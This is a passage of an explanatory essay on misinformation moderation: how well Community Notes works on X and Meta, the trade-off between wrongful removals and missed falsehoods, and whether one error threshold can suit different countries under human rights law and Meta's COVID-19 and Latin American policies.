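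The volunteers judge whether a post needs a note as well as whether the note is accurate. *Fact-check? True!*, the study of posts that X users asked Grok to check, includes the ratings of notes disputing those posts. In 54.3% of the "not helpful" ratings, raters gave as a reason that the post didn't need a note, and in 29.4%, that the note was incorrect. Some raters who said no note was needed may have thought the post was true, but others may have considered it a joke or too trivial to correct. A rater who thinks an error isn't worth correcting is making a judgement about M.

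### How well the notes work

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) followed 437,396 notes from the programme's public launch in November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later disappeared when their status changed. Many notes deserve to be rejected, so a low display rate isn't necessarily a failure. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 74% of the accurate notes it examined about the 2024 US election never appeared. In simulations cited by Wack and colleagues, the algorithm suppressed more than 40% of helpful notes, and coordinated groups making up 5% to 20% of raters could block the notes they targeted.

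Notes that do appear reduce reposts substantially if they come early. One analysis found that they cut reposts by 46% over the following two days. The reduction was about 50% when the note appeared within 12 hours of the post, but close to zero after 47 hours. On average, a helpful note takes 26 hours to appear. If a post has already had 80% of its reposts by then, halving the rest prevents only 10% of the total.

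Volunteers also avoid rating notes on difficult posts. Among the 2,250 vaccine posts that Wack and colleagues studied, X displayed a note on 10.5% of those that people had judged easy to check, but on only 4.6% of those judged both plausible and hard to check. Volunteers had proposed just as many notes on the harder posts, but X didn't display them mainly because fewer people rated them, not because the raters disagreed. So the absence of a note doesn't always reflect a considered decision to leave a post alone, and notes are most often missing from plausible, hard-to-check posts, where a correction might help most.

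The shortage of ratings may be getting worse. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that volunteers and AI tools submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Those figures imply that total ratings rose by only about 3%, though the newer notes had had less time to collect them. Eight AI contributors produced just over half of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). These tools extend coverage, since most of their successful notes are on posts for which no person had proposed one, but people still have to rate the notes that AI writes.

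Writing notes together might improve them, especially when partners don't know each other's party. Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, had 432 Americans write notes on political posts alone, then revise them with a partner. Experts rated the joint notes 3.4 out of 10, compared with 2.9 for the solo notes, although some of the gain may have come from having a second try. The average improvement was 0.76 points when partners didn't know each other's party, but only 0.16 when they did, even in pairs from the same party.

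Meta's version shows how far caution can reduce coverage. Mündges reports that it produced about 50,000 notes in the United States in a year and a half. In the European Union, Meta applied fact-checking labels to more than 49 million pieces of content in 2025. These counts aren't directly comparable, because Meta's software automatically copies a fact-check to matching posts, whereas each note covers a single post. Copying gives fact-checks an advantage when the same falsehood appears on hundreds of pages, but it also spreads the mistake when the fact-checker is wrong. Notes also don't reduce a post's reach on Meta's platforms, whereas a rating of "false" did.

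Notes also don't seem to improve what their recipients post later. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, tracked 19,854 accounts on X for four weeks before and after a note appeared, using similar posts without a displayed note for comparison. They found no overall change in how much these accounts posted or how much of it was misleading. The quarter of accounts that had been most misleading before the note posted 10.2% more afterward.

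### Complaints, replies and votes

Platforms could also involve users in decisions to remove posts. Chang, Segura and Zhang (2024), in *Decentralizing Content Moderation*, use a bargaining model to compare several ways of doing this. In the model, a post is worth v to its author and does harm h to somebody who wants it removed, and it should be removed if h is greater than v. Over-removal means removing a post when v is greater than h, and under-removal means leaving it up when h is greater than v.

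Under the simplest procedure, the person harmed can flag the post at a cost c, and the platform removes it with probability p. Under counter-notice, the person who posted it can reply, and the person harmed must then either drop the complaint or incur a further cost to pursue it. Chang and colleagues conclude that counter-notice produces the least over-removal.

Suppose c is 0.1, p is 0.5, and someone objects to a sewing volunteer's post for which v is 0.8 and h is 0.3. Flagging the post brings the complainant an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 at a cost of 0.1, so the complainant flags it, and it has a 50% chance of being removed. Under counter-notice, the complainant can foresee that the volunteer will reply and that pressing the case would then cost 0.2 in total. This is more than the expected gain of 0.15, so the complainant doesn't flag the post and it stays up.

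This protection depends on authors finding it worthwhile to reply. If the platform sides with complainants 95% of the time, an author whose post is worth 1 gains only 0.05 on average by replying. If the burden of replying is 0.06, nobody replies and every complaint leads to removal.

Voting produces the least under-removal in the model, because the people harmed by a post can remove it without waiting for an uncertain ruling if there are enough of them to win the vote. If there are too few, voting works no better than flagging. Voting also ignores how much each person gains or loses. If six people each lose 0.1 from a post and four each gain 0.9, the six can vote to remove it even though it does six times as much good as harm.

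A longer exchange could in theory eliminate both errors. The two sides would reply until one gave up, somewhat as editors do on Wikipedia's discussion pages, and whoever had more at stake would hold out longer. But when Chang and colleagues account for the time and effort of arguing, users do best with an immediate decision based on the average harm and value of such posts, much like a spam filter's. In practice, the side that holds out longer may also not be the one with more at stake, since someone paid to argue can outlast a nurse who has just finished a shift.

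The biggest difficulty in applying the model to misinformation is that it defines errors without regard to truth. If an accurate post exposes a fraudster, who loses 0.9 as a result, and its author values the post at 0.3, then under the model, leaving it up is a mistake. The calculation leaves out the people the fraudster would have cheated next.

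## Can one acceptable error rate be defended across societies?

A citizen panel or a user vote has to represent some particular public, but Facebook has users in nearly every country. Treating all these users alike could mean having the same error rate in every country, weighing missed misinformation against wrongly removed speech the same way everywhere, or choosing each country's threshold by the same procedure. A platform usually can't do both of the first two.

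### One classifier in two countries

Suppose users in each of two countries write a million posts. Misinformation makes up 1% of the posts in Country A and 5% in Country B. The platform uses the same software in both countries, with the two settings from the earlier million-post example. The lenient setting catches 90% of the misinformation and wrongly removes 1% of the acceptable posts. The strict setting catches 60% and wrongly removes 0.1%.

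| | Country A (1% misinformation) | Country B (5% misinformation) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: correct removals | 9,000 | 45,000 |
| Lenient: mistaken removals | 9,900 | 9,500 |
| Lenient: precision | 48% | 83% |
| Lenient: harm if W = M | 10,900 | 14,500 |
| Strict: correct removals | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Strict: mistaken removals | 990 | 950 |
| Strict: precision | 86% | 97% |
| Strict: harm if W = M | 4,990 | 20,950 |

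At the lenient setting, an acceptable post has the same 1% chance of removal in both countries, but more than half of the removals in Country A are wrong, compared with about one in six in Country B.

Now suppose the platform considers the two mistakes equally bad everywhere. It should use the strict setting in Country A and the lenient one in Country B, where there is five times as much misinformation. Precision would then be similar in both countries (86% and 83%), but an acceptable post would be ten times as likely to be removed in Country B.

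To equalise the false-positive rates, the platform would have to weigh the same mistakes differently in each country. Suppose it removes a post whenever the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to appear on misinformation as on an acceptable post. A post that just meets this threshold has a 50% probability of being misinformation in Country A and an 84% probability in Country B, where misinformation is more common. By the threshold formula, the platform is then acting as though a wrongful removal were as bad as a miss in Country A but about five times as bad in Country B.

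A careful user in Country B could still object to a common weight, because what other people there write makes her ten times as likely to lose a post. The removals also spare her more misinformation, but that helps her little if she wouldn't have believed it. To protect her, a platform could cap the false-positive rate in every country and accept that it will miss more misinformation in Country B.

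### Disagreeing about facts or about values

The harm each mistake does also depends on local conditions, such as the strength of hospitals and the supply of vaccines. The Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, an April 2023 opinion on Meta's pandemic rules, quotes Meta's figures that 80% of people in high-income countries had received at least one vaccine dose, compared with 13% in low-income countries. Where hospitals are weak and many people are still deciding about a vaccine, a false claim about it can do more damage. But if a country has hardly any doses, a rumour stops few people from getting one.

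A lack of press freedom can raise both harms. Where the government controls the newspapers, there may be nobody to contradict a fake cure, which raises M, and a wrongly removed post may have been the only criticism of the health ministry that people could read, which raises W. So a platform that knows only that a country lacks a free press doesn't know which way to move its threshold. Distrust of institutions doesn't settle the direction either. People who distrust the ministry may be readier to believe a fake cure, but also readier to take its removal as proof that it works. Poor language coverage makes the software less accurate, so the platform has to accept more of at least one kind of mistake.

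Two people differ in values if they agree on all these facts about a particular country and still want different thresholds there. It is often hard to tell whether a disagreement is of this kind. The Khazanah Research Institute in Malaysia told the Oversight Board that if Meta had to have one global policy, it should err on the side of caution and keep removing harmful claims about COVID-19. The American Civil Liberties Union warned that Meta couldn't reliably separate fact from opinion and experience at that scale, so it would stifle legitimate speech. The Cato Institute also opposed continued removals, arguing that they encouraged further censorship and gave power to fallible authorities.

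Some of the apparent conflict in values between Khazanah and Cato may come from their having different countries in mind. Khazanah stressed that access to reliable health information varies, so it might accept fewer removals where everyone has a doctor to ask. Cato's argument applies wherever authorities are fallible, and better data on vaccination would probably not change its position. In the surveys described earlier, average attitudes differ between countries, but people within each country also disagree widely.

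### Universalism, relativism and pluralism

A universalist holds that the right way to weigh the two mistakes doesn't depend on where people live. A poisoned patient or a silenced doctor matters as much in Haiti as in Sweden. This supports a common weight, but the two-country example shows that it doesn't support a common error rate.

Critics usually object that people who write universal standards tend to treat their own habits as universal. Of the 181 public comments that the Oversight Board received on COVID-19, 164 came from Europe, the United States and Canada. None came from sub-Saharan Africa or from the Middle East and North Africa, though the Board also held discussions with people from several regions, including Africa. This is a good reason to doubt that any particular standard is universal, but it doesn't show that a universal standard is impossible.

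A relativist thinks the right trade-off for a society is the one its own values support. This appeals to anyone who thinks a company's staff in California shouldn't decide how much risk Malaysians take. But relativists have to say whose values count as the society's, since an indigenous community's values are as local as a health ministry's. Saiph Savage, an academic who commented on the COVID-19 rules, pointed out that removals and penalties affected indigenous communities, whose religious beliefs led them to speak differently about treatment.

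In practice, a country's government is best placed to announce its values. The Board noted the United Nations' concern that some governments had used the pandemic as a pretext to erode democracy. People in Asia told the Board that governments had used the threat of misinformation to target the media and silence dissent. A platform that accepts such a government's account of "local values" sides with the government against citizens who reject that account. Surveys and independent local groups are better evidence, though people who fear punishment may not answer honestly. Relativists also have trouble explaining why outsiders must respect local values, since this requirement is itself a universal rule.

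The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin defended a third view, value pluralism, which holds that there are many genuine values, that they conflict, and that no single ranking of them is correct. He denied that this was relativism. On his view, free speech and health are both real goods even in a society that neglects one of them, so a society can go wrong by sacrificing one for almost no benefit.

The American political philosopher John Rawls argued that even reasonable people will go on disagreeing because the evidence is complicated, they weigh the same considerations differently, and their lives have taught them different things. He concluded that it is unreasonable to use political power to impose a view of how to live on people who reasonably reject it.

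Pluralism suggests that a range of weights for the two mistakes is defensible. Suppose reasonable people can consider a wrongful removal between one and five times as bad as a miss. In Country A, the strict setting is best across that whole range, as in the earlier example. In Country B, the lenient setting is best if the two mistakes are equally bad, and the strict one is best if a wrongful removal is five times as bad. Both settings are therefore defensible in Country B, and which one it gets depends on who chooses.

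Pluralists may tolerate more restriction of speech than a government's critics would like. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls asked liberal countries to tolerate some non-liberal ones, provided those countries respect a short list of human rights and let citizens dissent and receive an answer. His list protects freedom of thought but contains no general right to free speech. A government that jails doctors for questioning its advice would still not meet these conditions.

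### Article 19 as a shared standard

Human rights law is the obvious candidate for a standard that no single company or country invented. More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. Its Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information across borders, and sets conditions that any restriction must meet.

The Covenant binds states, not companies. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, suggested in a 2018 report to the Human Rights Council that platforms use Article 19 as a framework for their own rules. In March 2021 Meta committed to voluntary UN principles for businesses on respecting human rights, and the Oversight Board applies the Article 19 tests to Meta's policies.

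The tests address different parts of the trade-off. Legality requires a rule to be clear enough that people know what it forbids. Meta banned the claim that social distancing orders were really a way to install 5G equipment, which is fairly specific. It also banned claims that distancing doesn't help prevent the spread of COVID-19, which might include an honest argument about how much it helps.

A restriction must also have a legitimate aim from a fixed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Protecting a government from embarrassment is not on the list, so the official's benefit from removing criticism, E in the earlier formula, should be given no weight.

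Necessity requires the least intrusive measure that works, so a platform should use a label instead of a removal if the label would prevent as much harm. Proportionality then requires weighing the harm a restriction does against what it protects, which amounts to comparing W with M.

The tests don't produce a number for that comparison. A platform that removes false vaccine claims at 70% probability and one that waits for 95% could both argue that they are acting proportionately. Defenders can answer that judges routinely apply proportionality without numbers, and that decided cases gradually narrow the room for disagreement. But software that sorts millions of posts needs a stated threshold, which a judge deciding one case does not. So even a platform that adopts Article 19 is still open to Douek's complaint that platforms lack a settled doctrine for weighing interests.

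A 2021 report by Irene Khan, Kaye's successor, gives reasons to take both mistakes seriously. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* recounts that Khan warned that misinformation polarises politics and destroys trust in institutions, and also raised concerns about overly broad laws against "fake news". The Board adds that such laws have served as a pretext for censoring journalists and dissidents.

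Article 19 also leads to different results for companies and governments. The Board thinks Meta may demote some misleading posts or attach corrections to them, but that a state pursuing similar restrictions would violate people's rights. This fits the view that more powerful institutions should face stricter limits, but it means platforms can't simply copy their thresholds from the law that governs states.

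### American and European courts

Even democracies with independent courts read the right to free speech differently. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Alvarez had falsely told a local water board that he held the Medal of Honor. Four justices rejected the idea that the First Amendment generally doesn't protect false statements, and suggested that the government could expose such lies by publishing a list of real recipients. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but with a reservation that the treaty's ban on incitement to hatred can't override American free-speech protections.

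The European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on speech that are "necessary in a democratic society", and the European Court of Human Rights asks whether each one is proportionate. The Court gives national authorities some latitude, known as the margin of appreciation, partly because they know local conditions better than international judges. It has repeatedly let countries punish Holocaust denial, which American law generally protects.

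A country's history can affect whether a restriction on speech is justified. In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland for convicting a Turkish politician who had called the Armenian genocide an "international lie". The judges thought that some countries' histories helped to justify their laws against Holocaust denial, but they found no comparable connection between Switzerland and the killings in the Ottoman Empire. Two countries could therefore apply the same test to similar statements and properly reach different answers.

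American and European law also differ less than they first appear to. Two other justices in *Alvarez* voted against the medals law because they thought it did more damage to speech than its benefits justified, which is close to the European approach. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court sided with a man whom Ukraine had convicted for distributing, during an election, a forged newspaper that reported the president's death. But American judges generally demand much stronger reasons than European judges do before a government may restrict speech for its content. A platform that promises to follow human rights law still has to choose between these approaches or find a position between them.

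### One global policy on COVID-19

In July 2022, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, asked the company's Oversight Board whether Meta should keep removing false claims about the pandemic or switch to milder measures such as labels (Clegg, 2022, *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*). By that month Meta had removed 27 million pieces of COVID-19 misinformation from Facebook and Instagram and restored 1.3 million of them after appeals. That is about 5%, but Meta didn't review every appeal, so the share of mistaken removals may have been higher.

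Meta was removing about 80 specific claims that public health authorities had judged false and likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm. According to the Oversight Board, Meta asked a health authority whether one of these claims, that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks, was false and whether it could lead people to refuse a vaccine. The authority found no evidence for the claim, though it noted cases of myocarditis, or inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in teenage boys and young men. It also concluded that unfounded fear could put people off vaccination.

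Meta asked about p and M, but not about what people would lose if the platform removed true reports of heart problems along with the false claim. Exceptions for personal experiences, questions and satire gave such reports some protection. A man could describe his own myocarditis as long as he didn't make a categorical claim about the vaccine or tell others to avoid it.

The Board wanted to consider different rules for different countries, but Meta all but ruled this out. The company argued that users wouldn't know which rules applied to them, and that posts would cross borders and escape removal. It also predicted that reviewers covering several countries would mistakenly remove posts in countries where they were allowed. Board members disagreed about the risks and complained that Meta's position had hindered their efforts to reconcile their views.

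A single global policy can leave people in some countries worse off. Suppose a wrongful removal does 4 units of harm in each of two countries, while a correct removal averts 1 unit in the country with good hospitals and 16 in the country without them. The platform should then remove posts that are more than 80% likely to be false in the first country and more than 20% likely in the second. Under one global policy, a post that is 60% likely to be false must stay up in both countries or come down in both. On average, removing it leaves people in the first country 1 unit worse off (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4) and people in the second 8 units better off (0.6 × 16 − 0.4 × 4). A platform that counts everybody equally should therefore remove it in both.

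Khazanah's advice follows the same reasoning, and experts from other countries, especially poorer ones, supported it. But under this advice, people in the first country lose posts that a separate threshold would have left up. Separate thresholds are worse only if the confusion they cause does more than 1 unit of harm for each such post. Meta's worries about reviewers and borders might justify concluding that they are worse, but these worries are predictions about error rates, and the company could have tested them.

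The Board concluded that Meta should keep its policy for as long as the World Health Organization considered COVID-19 a global emergency. It accepted the policy as proportionate but urged Meta to find out which claims it was removing too often or too seldom, and to reassess all 80 claims with a wider range of experts, including dissenters. Meta had already needed to revise at least two of the claims, one about the origin of the virus and one about its death rate.

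The COVID-19 emergency ended on May 5, 2023, about two weeks after the Oversight Board's opinion. In its response, *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*, Meta declined to reassess the claims one by one. It would now remove them only in countries that still considered COVID-19 an emergency, and only when it became aware of a particular post. Meta still said country-by-country moderation was infeasible at scale, so it gave up enforcing the policy at scale in order to apply it by country.

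### Blocking posts in a single country

Meta treats countries differently on a large scale when it believes the law requires it. It restricts some posts that comply with its own rules but break a country's law. Meta reported more than 84.6 million of these restrictions in the second half of 2024 and 35 million in the first half of 2025. It later reported a further fall to just over 27 million in the second half of 2025. Meta attributes the decline mainly to fewer automated blocks in Indonesia.

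These totals show that Meta can hide huge numbers of posts in one country while leaving them up elsewhere. They don't show that it could accurately judge health claims country by country, which would also take local medical knowledge. They also don't show how many of the posts were misinformation, or how many of the laws would pass the Article 19 tests.

Local blocking removes a post only for people living under the law that forbids it. A relativist may see this as a sensible compromise, since it stops one country's law from deciding what everybody else can read. If a government has Meta block a doctor's criticism of a vaccination campaign, though, her own patients can't read it, even though foreigners can. The block may be lawful and still unjustified. But if Meta refuses, the government might block the whole platform, and the patients would lose everything else on it too.

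### Taking community notes abroad

In its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out of the expansion of community notes and how to weigh the relevant factors against one another "in a scalable manner". Notes leave posts up, so the mistakes here are displaying a misleading note and failing to display an accurate one. The Board gave its opinion in March 2026 but neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion.

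| Conditions in the country | What could go wrong | The Board's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Repression and weak civil society | The state identifies and punishes people who write notes | Leave out until Meta shows that its privacy protections work |
| Large disinformation networks | Coordinated accounts manipulate the ratings | Leave out at first |
| Crisis or long conflict | Notes arrive too late or encourage violence | Do not introduce notes |
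| High-risk election | Notes mislead voters or arrive too late | Do not introduce notes before or during the election if safeguards are inadequate |
| Languages Meta can't support | Some groups can't take part properly | Delay |
| Several overlapping social divisions | Majority groups agree on a harmful note about a minority | Use extreme caution |
| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Too few people, or only some groups, take part | Leave out |

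All seven factors concern a country's circumstances. The Board didn't suggest that people in some countries care less about free speech or deserve less protection. In that respect its approach is universalist, because it applies the same rights everywhere and varies its advice with the facts.

Social divisions are a factor because X's notes algorithm, on which Meta based its own, represents disagreement between raters along a single line, using whichever division best explains the ratings. One expert told the Board that in some countries that division might be people's feelings about a football star.

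Suppose two rival groups each make up 45% of a country, and a minority that both dislike makes up the other 10%. If both large groups approve a false note about the minority, the algorithm counts their shared prejudice as agreement between opponents and displays the note. Experts told the Board that an algorithm could account for several divisions at once, but Meta hadn't indicated that its version would.

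Missing notes are also a serious problem in a crisis. After a knife attack in Southport, England, in 2024, riots broke out amid false rumours about the attacker. The Oversight Board cites research on five prominent X accounts that spread false information during the riots and had more than 430 million views. Only one of the 1,060 posts they shared at the height of the violence received a note, though many of the others may not have needed one.

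The Board told Meta to give more weight to harms that the notes could cause or increase than to harms they might fail to prevent. This resembles the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The weighting matters most in repressive countries. The Board considered comments from several organisations, including the Cuban human rights group Cubalex, and accepted that notes could help people challenge official lies if the writers stayed anonymous. But the state might punish writers it identified, so the Board preferred to wait for proof that Meta could protect them.

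The Board didn't say how much more the first kind of harm should count, so Meta would still choose the weights. The Board acknowledged that its guidance couldn't be absolute, and that several moderate risks might together justify leaving a country out. It asked Meta to submit its criteria every six months during the initial expansion, with evidence of how it had applied them to each country.

### The tests in Latin America

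On September 9, 2026, Meta began testing community notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, from Mexico to Argentina. Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) reports that the company left out Brazil, its largest market in the region. Users could sign up to write and rate notes, but nobody else would see the notes during the test. Professional fact-checking would continue for now. Meta hoped notes would eventually replace it, but gave no date.

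The list includes Nicaragua and Venezuela. Freedom House, an American organisation whose rankings the Board had recommended consulting, has rated both "not free" for years. The Oversight Board (2026) responded the next day that its risk factors "certainly exist in some of the countries". It welcomed the decision to test first but had not yet received Meta's first report on its criteria. It also wanted Meta to review how notes were performing in the United States before expanding them, and not to treat them as a direct replacement for fact-checking.

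A hidden test protects readers from misleading notes, but it protects contributors less, because a government could want to know who they are as soon as they sign up. Meta told the Board that it keeps contributors' records separate from their user profiles, but in March the Board didn't have enough technical detail to judge whether this was adequate.

Meta promised to evaluate the results country by country. Mündges objects that Meta didn't say what result would count as success, such as how quickly notes must appear or how many viral falsehoods they must cover. Without such targets, Meta could call almost any result good enough. The American results suggest that coverage should be one of these targets. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking organisation had debunked.

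Even if notes and fact-checks worked well within each country, they could miss posts that cross borders. Mündges points out that people outside the United States can't see notes written by American users, and that Meta discourages fact-checkers from labelling posts by publishers in other countries. A Mexican reader may therefore see a false American post with neither a note nor a label.

It is hard to say which policy would respect local values in Latin America. LatamChequea (2025), a network of fact-checkers in the region, wanted Meta to keep fact-checking and try community notes only as an addition. It argued that notes on X took 14 days on average to appear, longer than the 26 hours found in other research. The digital rights group Derechos Digitales complained in its submission, *Comentarios a Consejo Asesor de Contenido de Meta sobre notas comunitarias* (2025), that Latin American states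 had done too little about disinformation.

Voters have recently elected several right-wing leaders who promise hands-off regulation. Those leaders can claim a mandate, but they also rely on social media and may benefit from weaker checks on what they post. Fact-checkers have an interest too, since Meta funds some of their work. Nobody has shown that Meta planned the tests to please any government. If it deferred to local values, though, it would have to decide which of these groups expressed them.

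### Can every country use the same procedure?

Countries with different thresholds could still share the same rules for choosing and checking them. A platform might have to publish how often it makes both kinds of error in each country and language, explain why its thresholds differ, consult people who disagree with their government, and submit its reasons to an independent body. In Country B, this procedure could lead to either the lenient or the strict setting. People who disagreed with the decision would at least know what it was and could challenge it later.

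In 2023 the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish figures on misinformation removals and appeals by country and language. Meta replied that it already shared some data in Europe and would work towards publishing more. But the precision figures it began releasing in late 2025 were still global averages, which can't show where it makes most of its mistakes.

An independent reviewer also needs some power over the company. Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board’s Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout*, whose authors gave evidence to the Board, describes the March 2026 opinion as a meaningful check on Meta. But the opinion isn't binding, and the article cites reports that Meta has considered ending the Board's funding by 2028. A reviewer that depends on the company's money may hesitate to challenge it, though the Board has criticised Meta openly.

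The procedure works least well in countries where criticising the government could send people to prison, because citizens there can't freely discuss how much censorship they would accept. These are also the countries where people most need it. Exiles can speak for some citizens, but they may want different things from those who stayed. A platform may therefore have to choose a threshold in these countries without a credible public decision to follow. It can still refuse to treat embarrassment to the government as a reason for removal, and publish its reasons where people outside the country can criticise them.
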